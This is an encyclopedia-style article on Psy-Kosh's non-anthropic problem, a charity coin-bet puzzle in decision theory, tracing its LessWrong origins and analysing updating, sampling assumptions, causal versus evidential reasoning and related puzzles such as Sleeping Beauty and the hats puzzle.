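# Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem

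## The puzzle and its two answers

Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given goals and beliefs should choose. It arose in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, and is named after a pseudonymous commenter there. Ten people who all want the same thing face a bet on a coin. If they discuss the bet beforehand, they should agree to turn it down. But after the coin lands, some of them learn that the decision is theirs, and a short, apparently sound calculation then favours accepting. Their goals have not changed, and they have learned only whether they are among those who must answer.

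### The rules

All ten participants care about how much money goes to VillageReach, a charity that works on health care in Africa. They may settle on a plan together. An experimenter then puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. On heads the experimenter picks one of the ten at random to be a "decider"; on tails, nine of them. Each participant learns his or her own status and nobody else's, so a decider cannot tell whether there are eight others or none. The experimenter asks every decider to say "yea" or "nay" and makes a donation that depends on the coin and the answers:

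| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| Every decider says "yea" | $100 | $1000 |
| Every decider says "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| The deciders disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

Participants who are not deciders do nothing, though they care about the donation as much as everyone else.

### The calculation in advance

A person's credence in a claim is the probability they assign to it. Before the toss, everyone's credence in tails is one half. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. At this stage the group needs a policy, which is a rule, set in advance, for what to do in each situation a person might be in. Only deciders have to act, so the obvious candidates are "if I am a decider, I say yea" and "if I am a decider, I say nay".

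If all ten adopt the "yea" policy, the expected donation is

0.5 × $1000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550.

The "nay" policy brings in $700 however the coin lands, which is $150 better.

Unanimous "nay" is the best the group can do. More complicated plans do worse because the deciders may disagree. If each decider tossed a private coin to choose an answer, nine deciders would almost never agree, and the expected donation would drop to about $202. The participants could also assign different answers to different people, but the best such plan, in which one person says "yea" if picked and the other nine say "nay", has an expected donation of only $355.

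### The calculation after the news

Now take a participant who has gone to her room and has just heard that she is a decider. This is evidence about the coin, since tails makes nine people deciders and heads makes only one. Bayesian updating is the standard method for revising credences on new evidence. One multiplies the earlier credence in each hypothesis by the probability that the evidence had under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Her chance of becoming a decider was 9/10 on tails and 1/10 on heads, so

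P(tails | I am a decider) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

Counting cases gives the same answer. There are ten ways to pick a single decider (heads) and ten ways to leave a single person out (tails), which makes twenty equally likely arrangements. A given participant is a decider in ten of them, and the coin landed tails in nine of those ten.

With a credence of 90% in tails, she works out the value of "yea" again:

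0.9 × $1000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910.

"Nay" still brings $700. "Yea" now looks better by $210, and every other decider, having heard the same thing, can do the same sum.

The arithmetic is correct. A participant who learns that she is *not* a decider should be 90% confident of heads, and for her the expected donation under a "yea" policy is 0.1 × $1000 + 0.9 × $100 = $190. Before the toss, each participant is equally likely to be a decider or not, and the average of $910 and $190 is $550, the group's original figure. The two calculations are based on the same set of probabilities and differ only in whether the expected donation is calculated before or after a participant learns her role.

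The same conflict arises if "nay" pays any fixed amount between $550 and $910, not just $700. The advance calculation then favours "nay" and the updated calculation favours "yea". Below $550, "yea" is better both before and after the news, and above $910, "nay" is. With "nay" at $700, "yea" is the better bet for anyone whose credence in tails exceeds two thirds, and learning that one is a decider raises that credence from one half to nine tenths.

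### Why the change of mind is odd

People often revise their plans when they learn something, and they are usually right to. Someone who means to walk to work may take the bus on hearing that it will rain. That person could have stated the whole policy the night before ("walk if it is dry, take the bus if it rains") and would have approved of it. The decider's case is different because the "nay" policy was already a policy for people who have learned that they are deciders. The group knew that at least one person was certain to learn this and knew how that person's credence would shift, and it still preferred "nay".

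Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency, which means wanting one choice in advance and another when the time comes, although one's goals have not changed. The usual objection to it is practical. Armstrong (2011) points out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that outsiders may be able to exploit an agent whose preferences shift predictably, by selling it something now that it will pay more to undo later. In this puzzle, the group should be willing before the toss to give up as much as $150 of the donation for a device that forces every decider to say "nay". A decider who trusts the updated calculation should then be willing to give up as much as $210 to switch the device off. A seller who charged close to those prices would collect money twice and leave the group with the bet it had paid to avoid.

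The figure of $910 also assumes that the deciders all answer alike. On tails the donation reaches $1000 only if eight other people also say "yea", and the decider has no control over them. Two established theories differ on whether she may count on their answers matching hers. Causal decision theory judges an act only by what it causes, holding other people's choices fixed. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what one would expect on learning that one had done it, including what similar people do. Armstrong gives the example of identical copies of one person, each of whom can be fairly sure that the others will choose as she does. On the causal theory she should ignore this because her choice does not cause theirs, but on the evidential theory she should take it into account. The ten participants are not copies, but they share a goal, face the same question and have the same evidence,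 so it seems natural to suppose that they will answer alike.

### Green rooms and paperclips

The puzzle grew out of a dispute about copied minds. On 8 September 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and the founder of LessWrong, published a post there called "Outlawing Anthropics: An Updateless Dilemma" (GreaterWrong, 2009). The post was about anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists, or from which of several observers one is. Some anthropic reasoning is trivial, such as inferring from our existence that our planet can support life. It becomes contentious in cases such as Sleeping Beauty, where a coin toss determines whether a woman wakes once or twice, with no memory of having woken before.

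In Yudkowsky's dilemma, the experimenter looks up a binary digit of pi that the subject does not know and counts it as heads or tails. Yudkowsky called this a logical coin. The subject goes to sleep, and the experimenter makes twenty copies. On heads, eighteen copies wake in green rooms and two in red rooms, and on tails the numbers are reversed. A copy who wakes in a green room has to say how likely heads is. Yudkowsky could see only two tenable answers, 50% and 90%, and the dilemma is designed as a problem for anyone who answers 90%.

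The experimenter puts an offer to all the copies in green rooms. If every one of them says yes, each copy in a green room receives $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. The copies care about one another, so what matters to each is the total. On heads the total is 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = +$12. On tails it is 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52. Before going to sleep, the subject values the policy of saying yes at

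0.5 × $12 + 0.5 × (−$52) = −$20,

and so hopes that the copies will refuse. A copy who wakes in a green room and moves to 90% confidence in heads gets

0.9 × $12 + 0.1 × (−$52) = +$5.60,

and accepts. Yudkowsky saw that a causal decision theorist might have trouble treating the answer as a joint one, and suggested an extra rule to help such agents coordinate: if the copies gave conflicting answers, everyone would lose $50.

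At first he suspected a simple accounting error, because the number of copies in green rooms enters the calculation twice, once in raising the probability of heads and once in multiplying the winnings. To test this, he replaced the copies' welfare with a goal that doesn't depend on the number of copies: the subject cares only about how many paperclips exist. If all the copies in green rooms accept, the experimenter creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. If they disagree, the experimenter destroys five. In advance, accepting is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 paperclip. In a green room, after the update, it is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6. The reversal still occurs, so double-counted winnings cannot be the whole explanation.

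Yudkowsky concluded that an agent able to rewrite its own reasoning would stop itself from updating on anthropic evidence, whatever its goals. He took this as a strong but uncomfortable argument against such updates. If observers may never draw conclusions from finding themselves in one situation rather than another, it is hard to explain why they should reject the idea that they are Boltzmann brains, hypothetical minds that form briefly from random fluctuations of matter.

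### The bucket of marbles

In a comment under the post, Psy-Kosh asked what was anthropic about the situation at all. The comment describes twenty ordinary, rational people who may meet beforehand and agree on a strategy. The experimenter has two buckets, one with eighteen green marbles and two red, the other with two green and eighteen red, and a logical coin decides which bucket is used. Each person draws a marble without looking and keeps it. Those who draw green then get the same offer as the copies in green rooms, with the same payments.

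One commenter took this to mean that a single person draws a marble and answers alone, and objected that the paradox would then vanish. On that reading the objection is correct. A lone drawer gets a green marble, and therefore the offer, nine times in ten from the mostly green bucket but only one time in ten from the other. The advance value of a policy of accepting is then 0.5 × 0.9 × $12 + 0.5 × 0.1 × (−$52) = +$2.80, so accepting is right both before and after updating. Psy-Kosh explained that all twenty people draw, until the bucket is empty, and that the outcome depends on the unanimous consent of those who hold green. Somebody always holds green, so the offer is always made, and half the time the bucket is the bad one. The advance value is −$20 again, while each holder of a green marble still has excellent reason to be 90% confident that the bucket is the mostly green one.

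Psy-Kosh concluded that if the green-room dilemma is an argument against anthropic updating, then the version with marbles is an argument against Bayesian updating in general, at least where the uncertainty concerns a logical coin. Yudkowsky added a note at the end of his post acknowledging that Psy-Kosh had turned the dilemma into a non-anthropic problem.

### From marbles to deciders

The version with ten people and a charity came more than a year later. Another pseudonymous contributor, cousin_it, posted "Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem" on 20 December 2010 (GreaterWrong, 2010). The post offers the ten-person story as a simpler statement of Psy-Kosh's problem. It replaces the digit of pi with an ordinary coin, and the separate gains and losses of twenty people with a single donation. The single donation makes the new version more like the paperclips than the green rooms, because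 the sum at stake no longer grows with the number of people on the winning side.

The bet has the same structure as the paperclip and green-room versions. Compared with the safe $700, "yea" gains $300 on tails and loses $600 on heads, so the possible loss is twice the possible gain. The loss is three times the gain in the paperclip version and a little over four times in the green-room version. At even odds, a bet is worth refusing whenever the loss is larger than the gain. At nine to one in one's favour, it is worth taking unless the loss is more than nine times the gain. All three bets fall between those limits, so each is worth refusing at even odds and taking at nine to one.

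cousin_it insisted that the news of being a decider was information of the regular kind, with "no anthropic funny business" about it, and that only one of the two answers could be correct. The post also ruled out an easy way of meeting the challenge. Readers on LessWrong already knew of updateless decision theory, on which one should follow the policy that looked best by one's original probabilities, and that theory yields "nay" at once. cousin_it gave no credit for citing it, or for pointing out that a consistent agent would stick to the original plan, unless the respondent could also find the mistake in the calculation that ends in $910.

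## What remains when copies and memory loss are removed

When cousin_it called the decider's news "regular" information, he was contrasting the problem with puzzles in which people split into copies or lose their memories. Philosophers disagree about whether the person in such a puzzle learns anything. The best known of these puzzles is Sleeping Beauty, and whether the charity bet should be called "non-anthropic" depends largely on how closely it resembles Sleeping Beauty.

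### Sleeping Beauty

On Sunday an experimenter puts Beauty to sleep and tosses a fair coin. She wakes on Monday either way. If it lands heads, she goes back to sleep and is not woken again. If it lands tails, she takes a drug that makes her forget Monday, and wakes again on Tuesday. Nobody tells her what day it is. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Adam Elga described the problem in the journal *Analysis*. According to *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024), Robert Stalnaker named the problem and Arnold Zuboff had devised an earlier version.

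"Halfers" say the probability of heads is one half. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake, so waking gives her no reason to change her mind. Armstrong connects this answer with the self-sampling assumption, under which an observer keeps the ordinary probability of each world she might be in and then, within each world, treats herself as a random pick from the observers there. The observers she counts are her reference class. Heads on Monday therefore gets 1/2, and the two tails awakenings get 1/4 each.

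"Thirders" answer one third. They rely on the self-indication assumption, which says that an observer should reason as if she were randomly selected from all the observers she might be in any possible world. Beauty cannot tell the three possible awakenings apart, so she assigns each a probability of 1/3, and only one follows heads.

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, standard updating does not allow Beauty to give heads a probability of 1/2 both on waking and after learning that the day is Monday, although each seems natural. A halfer who learns that it is Monday has to raise the probability of heads to 2/3, while a thirder reaches 1/2 on Monday only by starting from 1/3.

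Suppose the experimenter offers Beauty the charity bet, waking her once on heads and nine times on tails, and she expects to give the same answer every time. On Sunday she prefers "nay", as the group does before the toss. A thirder who wakes is 90% confident of tails, values "yea" at $910 and switches to "yea". A halfer still gives tails one half, values "yea" at $550 and says "nay". She avoids the conflict because she denies that waking is evidence about the coin. A halfer can give the same reply in the green-room dilemma, but only if she restricts the reference class to copies in green rooms, which keeps her at 50%. If she counts all twenty copies, she ends up at 90%, because all twenty exist whichever way the logical coin falls.

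### Why a decider cannot say the same

A participant in the charity bet is told that she is not a decider in half of all runs, whereas Beauty never finds that she is not awake. The participant also existed before the coin toss and knows which of the ten people she is.

In the original discussion, a commenter imagined two people drawing from two marbles. One marble is green, and the other is green if a coin lands heads and red if it lands tails. Anyone who draws red knows that the coin landed tails. But if red counts against heads, green must count for it, because a person's possible later credences must average out to her present one. Whoever draws green should be 2/3 confident of heads. The commenter thought the group should still plan as if the probability of heads were one half. Psy-Kosh replied that the payment rules might affect what to do, but could not change what a person holding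 a green marble should believe.

The two sampling assumptions agree about the ten participants, because ten people exist whether the coin lands heads or tails. Under either assumption, a decider who treats herself as a random one of the ten assigns 90% probability to tails. To get back to one half, she would have to include only deciders in her reference class, as though she had been certain to become one, but under the rules she might not have been chosen.

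Some halfers accept this. One of them, commenting on *Which Questions Are Anthropic Questions?* (2023) by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer dadadarren, described a Sleeping Beauty experiment with two people and no amnesia drug. On heads the experimenter wakes one of them, and on tails both, in separate rooms. The commenter gives heads a probability of one half in the classic problem but one third here, because on heads there is a real selection between two people and either could have been left asleep. In *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, Radford Neal likewise gives 9/10 as the standard Bayesian answer to a version of the marble puzzle with urns.

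### The open door

A commenter under cousin_it's post proposed a test that removes the participants' point of view. An outsider's single answer settles the donation for the whole group. Before she learns anything, she should say "nay", as the group should. Then she opens one of the ten doors at random and sees whether the person behind it is a decider.

Her figures are then the same as a participant's. "Yea" is worth $910 if she finds a decider and $190 if she does not, while "nay" is worth $700 either way. Her best policy is therefore to say "yea" if she finds a decider and "nay" otherwise. She is equally likely to find a decider or a non-decider, so this policy yields $805 on average, $105 more than always saying "nay". She would choose it before opening the door and would still want to follow it afterwards.

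If a host who knew everyone's role always opened a decider's door, finding a decider would give the outsider no evidence, and she should say "nay". A participant's own room is like the randomly opened door, because her assignment to it did not depend on what the experimenter was going to tell her. Her evidence is therefore as good as the outsider's, and so is her figure of 90%. The two differ in when they can act, since the outsider answers whatever she finds, while a participant answers only if she is a decider.

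### Psy-Kosh's inference

Psy-Kosh replied to Yudkowsky that the green-room argument would count equally against Bayesian updating in general. This reply is persuasive because few people would accept that conclusion, which would have them ignore a marble in their own hand as evidence. Psy-Kosh had limited the claim to logical coins just to match Yudkowsky's example, and agreed with another commenter that this feature seemed irrelevant.

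Psy-Kosh showed that a reversal of this kind cannot establish that anthropic updates in particular are at fault. This does not prove that anthropic updating is correct. Halfers can still reject it because Beauty was sure to wake, a reason that never depended on a bet. Psy-Kosh favoured anthropic updating, and suggested that a decider might be right to hold the updated credence and still right to choose as if she had never updated.

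### The case for calling it anthropic

Several commenters thought that the anthropic element was still there. One noted that $910 is the right figure only if all the deciders answer alike. If their answers are sure to match, each decider is in effect choosing for all of them, just as a copy would be. On this view, the hard part is for an agent to work out where else, among the situations it considers possible, the same reasoning is taking place, and what follows for its own choice. Drugs and duplication are not the source of that difficulty, and the commenter predicted that the puzzle would be no easier to solve than a version with copies. Another suggested that once a theory handled matching decisions correctly, nothing about anthropic reasoning would be left to explain.

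This does identify something the two kinds of puzzle share, but matching decisions also occur when everyone knows who they are and where they are in time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Armstrong notes that identical players who know they will choose alike can reason their way to cooperation, an idea Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. Matching decisions are therefore a broader subject than anthropics. They also don't affect the 90% probability, which would be the same if the other deciders answered at random.

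A different argument, made by one commenter, is that decision theory does not apply to an agent with no decision to make, so being told "you are not a decider" is equivalent to dying. On this view, the puzzle is mathematically the same as one in which tails produces nine copies of a person and heads produces only one. The argument is strong as a claim about choices, because no participant ever acts on the news that she is not a decider, just as Beauty never acts while she is asleep, and the available answers and payments are the same in both puzzles.

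As a claim about belief it is much weaker. A participant who is not a decider is sitting in her room, 90% confident of heads, and would do well to bet on heads at even odds. Even real death would not make survival uninformative. *Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* applies ordinary updating to humanity's survival of the Cold War and compares it to rolling five sixes in a row. The roller may have been lucky with a fair die, or lucky enough to have a loaded one. Likewise, humanity may have survived a very dangerous period or a less dangerous one than people feared, and Bayes' rule determines how much weight to give each.

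### Perspective or ordinary probability

In the 2023 post, dadadarren tries to say exactly where anthropic problems begin by comparing three ways of ending up in one of a hundred numbered rooms. In the first, an experimenter puts a hundred sleeping people into the rooms at random. In the second, a machine goes from room to room and creates one person in each. In the third, the machine creates all hundred people in a hallway, and they are then assigned to rooms at random. The chance of being in room 1 looks like 1% in every case, but dadadarren regards only the second as anthropic. Nothing random happens in it, and someone with a complete description of the world could still wonder which of the hundred people she was. In the other two cases, being in a different room would mean that the random assignment had turned out differently.

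By this criterion the charity bet is not anthropic. A record of the coin toss and the names of the people selected would tell every participant whether she was a decider. Beauty, by contrast, could know that the coin had landed tails and that she would wake twice, and still not know whether it was Monday or Tuesday.

The halfer who proposed the two-person experiment objected that a label should not change how probability works. This commenter attributed anthropic paradoxes to misapplied probability theory, above all to assuming a random selection where none took place, and cited Psy-Kosh's problem as a paradox that is just as puzzling in non-anthropic form. The example is a good one because the problem's reversal requires no uncertainty about one's location within a single world, so an account that traces anthropic paradoxes only to such uncertainty cannot explain it.

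One such explanation appeals to the first-person point of view. *Perspective Reasoning and the Solution to the Sleeping Beauty Problem* (Gao, 2018) treats this point of view as basic and traces the paradoxes of anthropic reasoning to it. In a January 2024 post, dadadarren applied a similar idea to the marble version. On this account, the 90% belongs to the individual who sees her own marble, and the 50% belongs to an impartial view from which the group makes its plan. The paradox comes from using the individual's figure in the group's calculation.

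One reply to that post casts doubt on the role of the first person. Suppose an outsider asks whether the participant with blonde hair, a red shirt and a bruised thumb has a green marble, knowing that the description fits exactly one person. If the answer is yes, the outsider should also move to 90%, and should accept the bet if the decision is hers. She does this without using the word "I", because she needs information about a particular person who was chosen without regard to the result, as with the open door.

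Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues more generally that observers are not essential to such puzzles. If three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand in another, a person who has an emerald but doesn't know the date would bet on being in the larger group. Someone holding a green ball from one of two piles, with three balls in one and five thousand in the other, would make the same bet, even though the balls are not observers. Burock thinks the difficulty is that these stories do not specify how the selection works. Suppose one box holds a single marble and another holds a hundred. If someone picks a box by a fair coin toss and shows you a marble from it, the two boxes are still equally likely. If they instead draw from all 101 marbles together, the marble almost certainly comes from the fuller box. An observation can favor one hypothesis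 over another only if it was not certain to occur under both.

The rules of the charity bet specify how deciders are selected. Somebody was certain to be a decider, but no particular participant was certain to be one. Burock's distinction therefore supports the 90% probability. It does not remove the change of mind, which occurs even though every probability in the story is known.

### What turns on the label

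In Sleeping Beauty, people's choices do not reveal which credence they hold. Armstrong points out that someone who combines the self-sampling assumption with evidential decision theory will generally choose as someone does who combines the self-indication assumption with causal decision theory. To see how, suppose that Beauty can buy a coupon each time she wakes, that it pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and that all her winnings go to one cause. On Sunday she knows that tails will mean two purchases. At a price of £x, her expected profit is

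0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5x = 1 − 1.5x,

so she wants her later selves to buy at anything below about 67p. On waking, the most she will pay depends both on her credence and on whether she counts the matching purchase on the other day:

| | Counts only this purchase (causal) | Counts both purchases (evidential) |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 50p | 67p |
| Thirder | 67p | 80p |

Two of the four combinations agree with the Sunday plan. The thirder who counts both purchases will pay too much, and she resembles the decider who arrives at $910. Beauty could correct this by adopting the halfer's credence or by no longer counting the other purchase, but an argument about bets cannot show which correction is right.

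The ten participants do not have the first option, because a decider cannot return to 50% without ignoring something she has learned. Any fault in the argument for "yea" must therefore lie in how she gets from a 90% credence in tails to a value of $910 for her own answer. That step is the same whether or not the puzzle is called anthropic.

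## Testing the argument for "yea"

Written out in full, the decider's reasoning has four premises:

1. Given that I am a decider, the coin is 90% likely to have landed tails.
2. The other deciders, if there are any, will answer as I do.
3. The value of my "yea" is the whole donation, weighted by my credences.
4. I should give the answer with the highest updated value.

Together, the four premises give an expected value of $910 for "yea" and $700 for "nay". Defenders of updateless decision theory reject the fourth premise. cousin_it wanted to find a mistake in the calculation itself, which would have to be in one of the first three.

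### Where the losses fall

The group's $550 is the average of $910, the value of a "yea" policy to a decider, and $190, its value to a non-decider. The decider's figure leaves out the cases in which the participant is a non-decider, where most of the losses fall. For a participant such as Alice, a "yea" policy loses money compared with "nay" only on heads, and in nine of the ten equally likely heads arrangements someone else is the sole decider.

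Nine-tenths of the policy's losses therefore come when Alice is not a decider and someone else is following the policy. One commenter imagined a participant called Charlie, who argues at the planning meeting for "yea" because anyone who becomes a decider will expect $910. Charlie has forgotten the runs in which he is not a decider and another person's "yea" costs the charity $600. This objection fully answers Charlie at the meeting, but it is less clear that it answers Alice once she is a decider, because she knows that this is not one of those runs.

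### What the group learns and what Alice learns

Some respondents on LessWrong disputed the first premise. They argued that the real decision-maker is the group of deciders, which learns nothing. Somebody was certain to become a decider, so learning that somebody did leaves the probability of tails at 50% and the expected value of "yea" at $550.

This is true of the body, but Alice also knows that she in particular is a decider, which was not certain beforehand. She has no reason to update only on the weaker fact and ignore this stronger one.

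The 90% also agrees with a plan made in advance if the payments are separate. Suppose each decider may buy a coupon that pays the charity $1 on tails, and nobody's purchase affects anyone else's. At a price of $x, a policy of buying has an expected profit before the toss of

0.5 × 9(1 − x) − 0.5x = 4.5 − 5x,

so the group should want its deciders to buy at anything below 90 cents. A decider with a 90% credence in tails will do exactly that. One who insisted on 50% would turn down good coupons.

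Ten people with accurate credences can still choose badly because the coin also determines whose answers count. Another commenter pointed out that if everyone guesses the coin from their own role, nine of the ten guess right in every run. The one who guesses wrong is the non-decider on tails and the only decider on heads. The experimenter therefore always collects answers from people who believe in tails, so the answers carry no information about the coin. The deciders are wrong half the time, even though each participant's credence is well founded.

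### Holding the other answers fixed

The second premise concerns the other deciders. A causal decision theorist treats their answers as settled, whatever they are, and asks what Alice's own answer would add. With a 90% credence in tails, her expected donations are:

| | The others would say "yea" | The others would say "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says "yea" | $910 | $10 |
| Alice says "nay" | $70 | $700 |

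The two small figures come from the case where the coin lands heads, so Alice is the only decider and nobody can disagree with her. On tails, a single dissenter reduces the donation to zero. Alice does best by giving the same answer as the others, whichever it is. Unanimous "yea" and unanimous "nay" are therefore both equilibria, meaning that no participant would gain by changing only their own answer.

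If Alice reasons causally, she compares figures within a column, so her reasoning can support either answer, depending on what she expects the others to do. The argument for "yea" depends on comparing $910 with $700, but causal reasoning gives her no reason to do this because those figures are in different columns. The second premise must therefore mean that the other deciders would agree with Alice whichever answer she gave, not just that they will in fact agree. She can rely on this only if she reasons evidentially.

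The stability of "yea" does not depend on updating. Before the toss, if the other nine plan to say "yea", Alice can expect a donation of $550 by joining them and $130 by planning to say "nay". If they plan to say "nay", she can expect $700 by joining them and $355 by planning to say "yea". Her plan affects the donation only when she is a decider, so learning that she is one cannot change which plan is better for her, given the others' plans.

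She may also be unsure what the other deciders will say. If each of them independently says "yea" with probability *q*, her own "yea" is worth 900*q*⁸ + 10 dollars and her "nay" is worth 630(1 − *q*)⁸ + 70. "Yea" is the better answer only when *q* exceeds about 71%. At that threshold she is indifferent, so there is a third equilibrium in which every decider says "yea" with a probability of about 71%. Its advance value is only about $160.

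Radford Neal used this kind of reasoning to argue that the marble version contains no inconsistency. In that version, a single refusal cancels the bet at no cost, and someone holding a green marble should accept only if each of the others is more than 95.5% likely to accept. People who have agreed to refuse will normally expect one another to refuse, so none has a reason to break the agreement. Deciders in the charity bet have an even stronger reason to keep such an agreement, because a lone "yea" among nine deciders would lose the charity $700.

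Neal accepted the awkward consequence that someone who is sure that all the others will take the bet should take it too. A critic objected that the group would then lose money on average. Neal replied that the group would lose an average of $22.80 a run if she refused, compared with $20 if she accepted. She can veto the bet only when she holds a green marble, and she is nine times as likely to hold one when the bet would make money.

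*The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox* separates the plan from Alice's own choice. On this account, she should base all her decisions on the 90%, but the plan is an agreement among all the participants, not one of her decisions. The agreement can still guide her because it is evidence of what the others will do. One commenter compared the case to agreeing to meet a friend at a pizzeria. On the way you notice a better one two blocks away, but you go to the agreed place because eating together matters more than the pizza.

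It is also not always best for people to answer alike. Neal reversed the payments in the marble version, so each red marble brings in $3 and each green one costs $1. If all the holders of green marbles accept, the group gains $20 on average. If each accepts with 95.5% probability, it gains $21.09, because a refusal is much more likely among the eighteen people who decide when the bet is bad than among the two who decide when it is good. A holder of a green marble who expects the others to follow this plan is indifferent between accepting and refusing. She therefore has no reason to abandon the plan, but Neal conceded that under standard theory she has no positive reason to follow it either.

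The second premise is therefore an assumption about the participants that does not follow from the rules of the bet. It is plausible for exact copies but less so for ten separate people.

### Dividing the responsibility

Suppose that the deciders' answers do match. The third premise then credits Alice with the entire donation, although on tails eight other people also had to say "yea". The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky, in conversation about the paperclip version, that each agent should count only a share of a joint result. Applied to the charity bet, this gives Alice one ninth of the donation on tails and all of it on heads:

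"yea": 0.9 × $1000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110

"nay": 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140

"Nay" has the higher value, and the two figures are the advance values of $550 and $700 divided by five. Alice is nine times as likely to be a decider on tails as on heads, so the update multiplies the relative weight of tails by nine. Dividing the donation on tails by nine cancels that factor, so heads and tails again have equal weight. The same cancellation occurs for any payments, as long as all the deciders are in the same position.

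In Armstrong's account, a person's degree of responsibility for a joint decision affects her choice, as do her credences and her decision theory. The idea has some intuitive support, since it seems natural to give each of ten people a tenth of the credit for a policy that needs all their votes to pass. Yudkowsky initially disliked the idea, but he was not comfortable with the alternatives either.

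The difficulty is that Alice cares about how much money the charity receives, not how much credit she gets. If her "yea" completes a unanimous vote on tails, the charity gets $1000 that it would otherwise have lost, so the effect of her vote is the full $1000 rather than a ninth of it. One critic made the general point that decision theory is about achieving one's goals and has no obvious place for shares of responsibility.

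The division rule also has to specify who shares the responsibility. With identical copies, one can divide by the number of people who have the same evidence. This fails in the charity bet because no other decider shares Alice's knowledge that she is Alice, so she would divide by one and get $910 again. The rule gives $140 for "nay" against $110 for "yea" only if she divides by the number of people whose answers are linked to hers, so it depends on the second premise. It then reproduces the group's ranking whatever the payments, so it gives no independent support for "nay". It is best regarded as an exact correction to the sum that still needs a justification.

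### When only one answer counts

A change in the rules supplies the justification. Suppose that the experimenter collects the deciders' answers, draws one at random and ignores the rest. On tails Alice's answer has a one-in-nine chance of counting, and on heads it is certain to count. Given that she is a decider and that her answer counts, the probability of tails is

(0.9 × 1/9) / (0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5.

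If someone else's answer counts, hers makes no difference. She should therefore choose as if tails were 50% likely, even though she is 90% confident of it, and say "nay". Her own answer brings the charity an expected $110 if she says "yea" and $140 if she says "nay". Bostrom's figures are the same, but the one-ninth is now an ordinary probability. "Nay" is $30 better whatever the others say, so unanimous "yea" is no longer an equilibrium.

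Some commenters treated this as the original puzzle in another form. If all the deciders answer alike, the donation is the same whichever answer the experimenter draws. The two sets of rules differ only when the deciders disagree. A causal reasoner has to consider that possibility, which is why her reasoning leads to a definite "nay" when one answer is drawn, but to two equilibria under the original rules.

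The change makes no difference to an evidential reasoner who is certain that all the answers match. If she says "yea", so will everyone else, and "yea" will be the answer drawn. She still calculates an expected value of $910, even though each decider acting separately on a 90% credence has a clear reason to say "nay" under these rules. She probably goes wrong by using the number of deciders twice. It raises her credence in tails, and then the matching assumption gives her control of all nine answers. The thirder who counts both of Beauty's purchases overpays for a coupon in the same way. The evidential reasoner counts her influence twice, which explains why the reversal survived when Yudkowsky replaced the copies' winnings with paperclips.

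### The Puzzle of the Hats

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010), in *The puzzle of the hats*, studied a similar conflict in a group with a common goal. Three players each receive a white or a black hat in the dark, with an independent 50% chance of either colour. The probability that the hats are not all the same colour is 3/4. When the lights come on, each player sees the other two hats but not her own. At least one player must see two hats of the same colour, and her credence that the three hats are not all the same colour falls to 1/2, since that now depends only on her own hat.

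A bookmaker exploits the difference. Before the lights come on, she charges the group a fair price of $3 for a bet that pays $4 if the hats are not all the same colour. Afterwards she offers to buy the bet back for $2, which a player with a credence of 1/2 should also consider fair. If several players volunteer to sell, she picks one at random. Whatever colours the hats are, the group loses $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and philosophers usually take vulnerability to one as a sign of irrationality.

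Bovens and Rabinowicz answer that rational players would not sell. Suppose that everyone who sees two matching hats volunteers. If all three hats match, all three players volunteer, and a given player has a one-in-three chance of making the sale. If they do not all match, she is the only volunteer and is certain to make it. Given that she is the one who sells, the probability that the hats differ is

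(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4.

She should therefore refuse to sell for less than $3, although her credence is still 1/2. Her betting rate, the price at which she would trade as a fraction of the payout, differs from her credence because her chance of making the sale depends on whether the bet is a good one. The calculation has the same form as the one for the random draw, and both give the probability that the group started with.

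Their solution also depends on one volunteer being enough. If the other players are going to volunteer, a player who holds back loses nothing when all the hats match, since somebody else will sell, and she saves the group $2 when they don't all match. Holding back raises the expected gain from zero to $1, so everyone volunteering is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in which all players follow the same rule is the one in which nobody sells.

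The charity bet requires unanimity, so a decider who says "nay" when all the others say "yea" lowers the expected donation from $910 to $70. The argument about betting rates does not help her either. If all the others say "yea", her own "yea" completes the vote whether the coin lands heads or tails, so supposing that it takes effect gives her no information about the coin. The argument does work if the others say "nay", because her "yea" can then bring about the bet only on heads, when she is the only decider and the bet loses $600.

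A small change to the rules brings the two puzzles closer together. Suppose that one "yea" committed the whole group to the bet. Universal "yea" would then be unstable, because a decider who expected it could raise the expected donation from $910 to $970 by saying "nay". Universal "nay" would be unstable too, since a lone "yea" would raise it from $700 to $910. Bovens and Rabinowicz found the same pattern when the bookmaker improves her second offer to $2.67. The advance values are:

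| | Second hats bet at $2.67 | Charity bet if one "yea" is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody volunteers | $0 | $700 |
| Everyone eligible volunteers | −$0.33 | $550 |
| Everyone eligible volunteers with the equilibrium probability | $0.14 (at 29%) | $771 (at 17%) |
| Only one person, named in advance, volunteers if eligible | $0.33 | $805 |

The $805 equals the value of the outsider's policy when a door is opened at random. The person named in advance provides the same kind of evidence as the random door, because the group chose her without regard to the coin.

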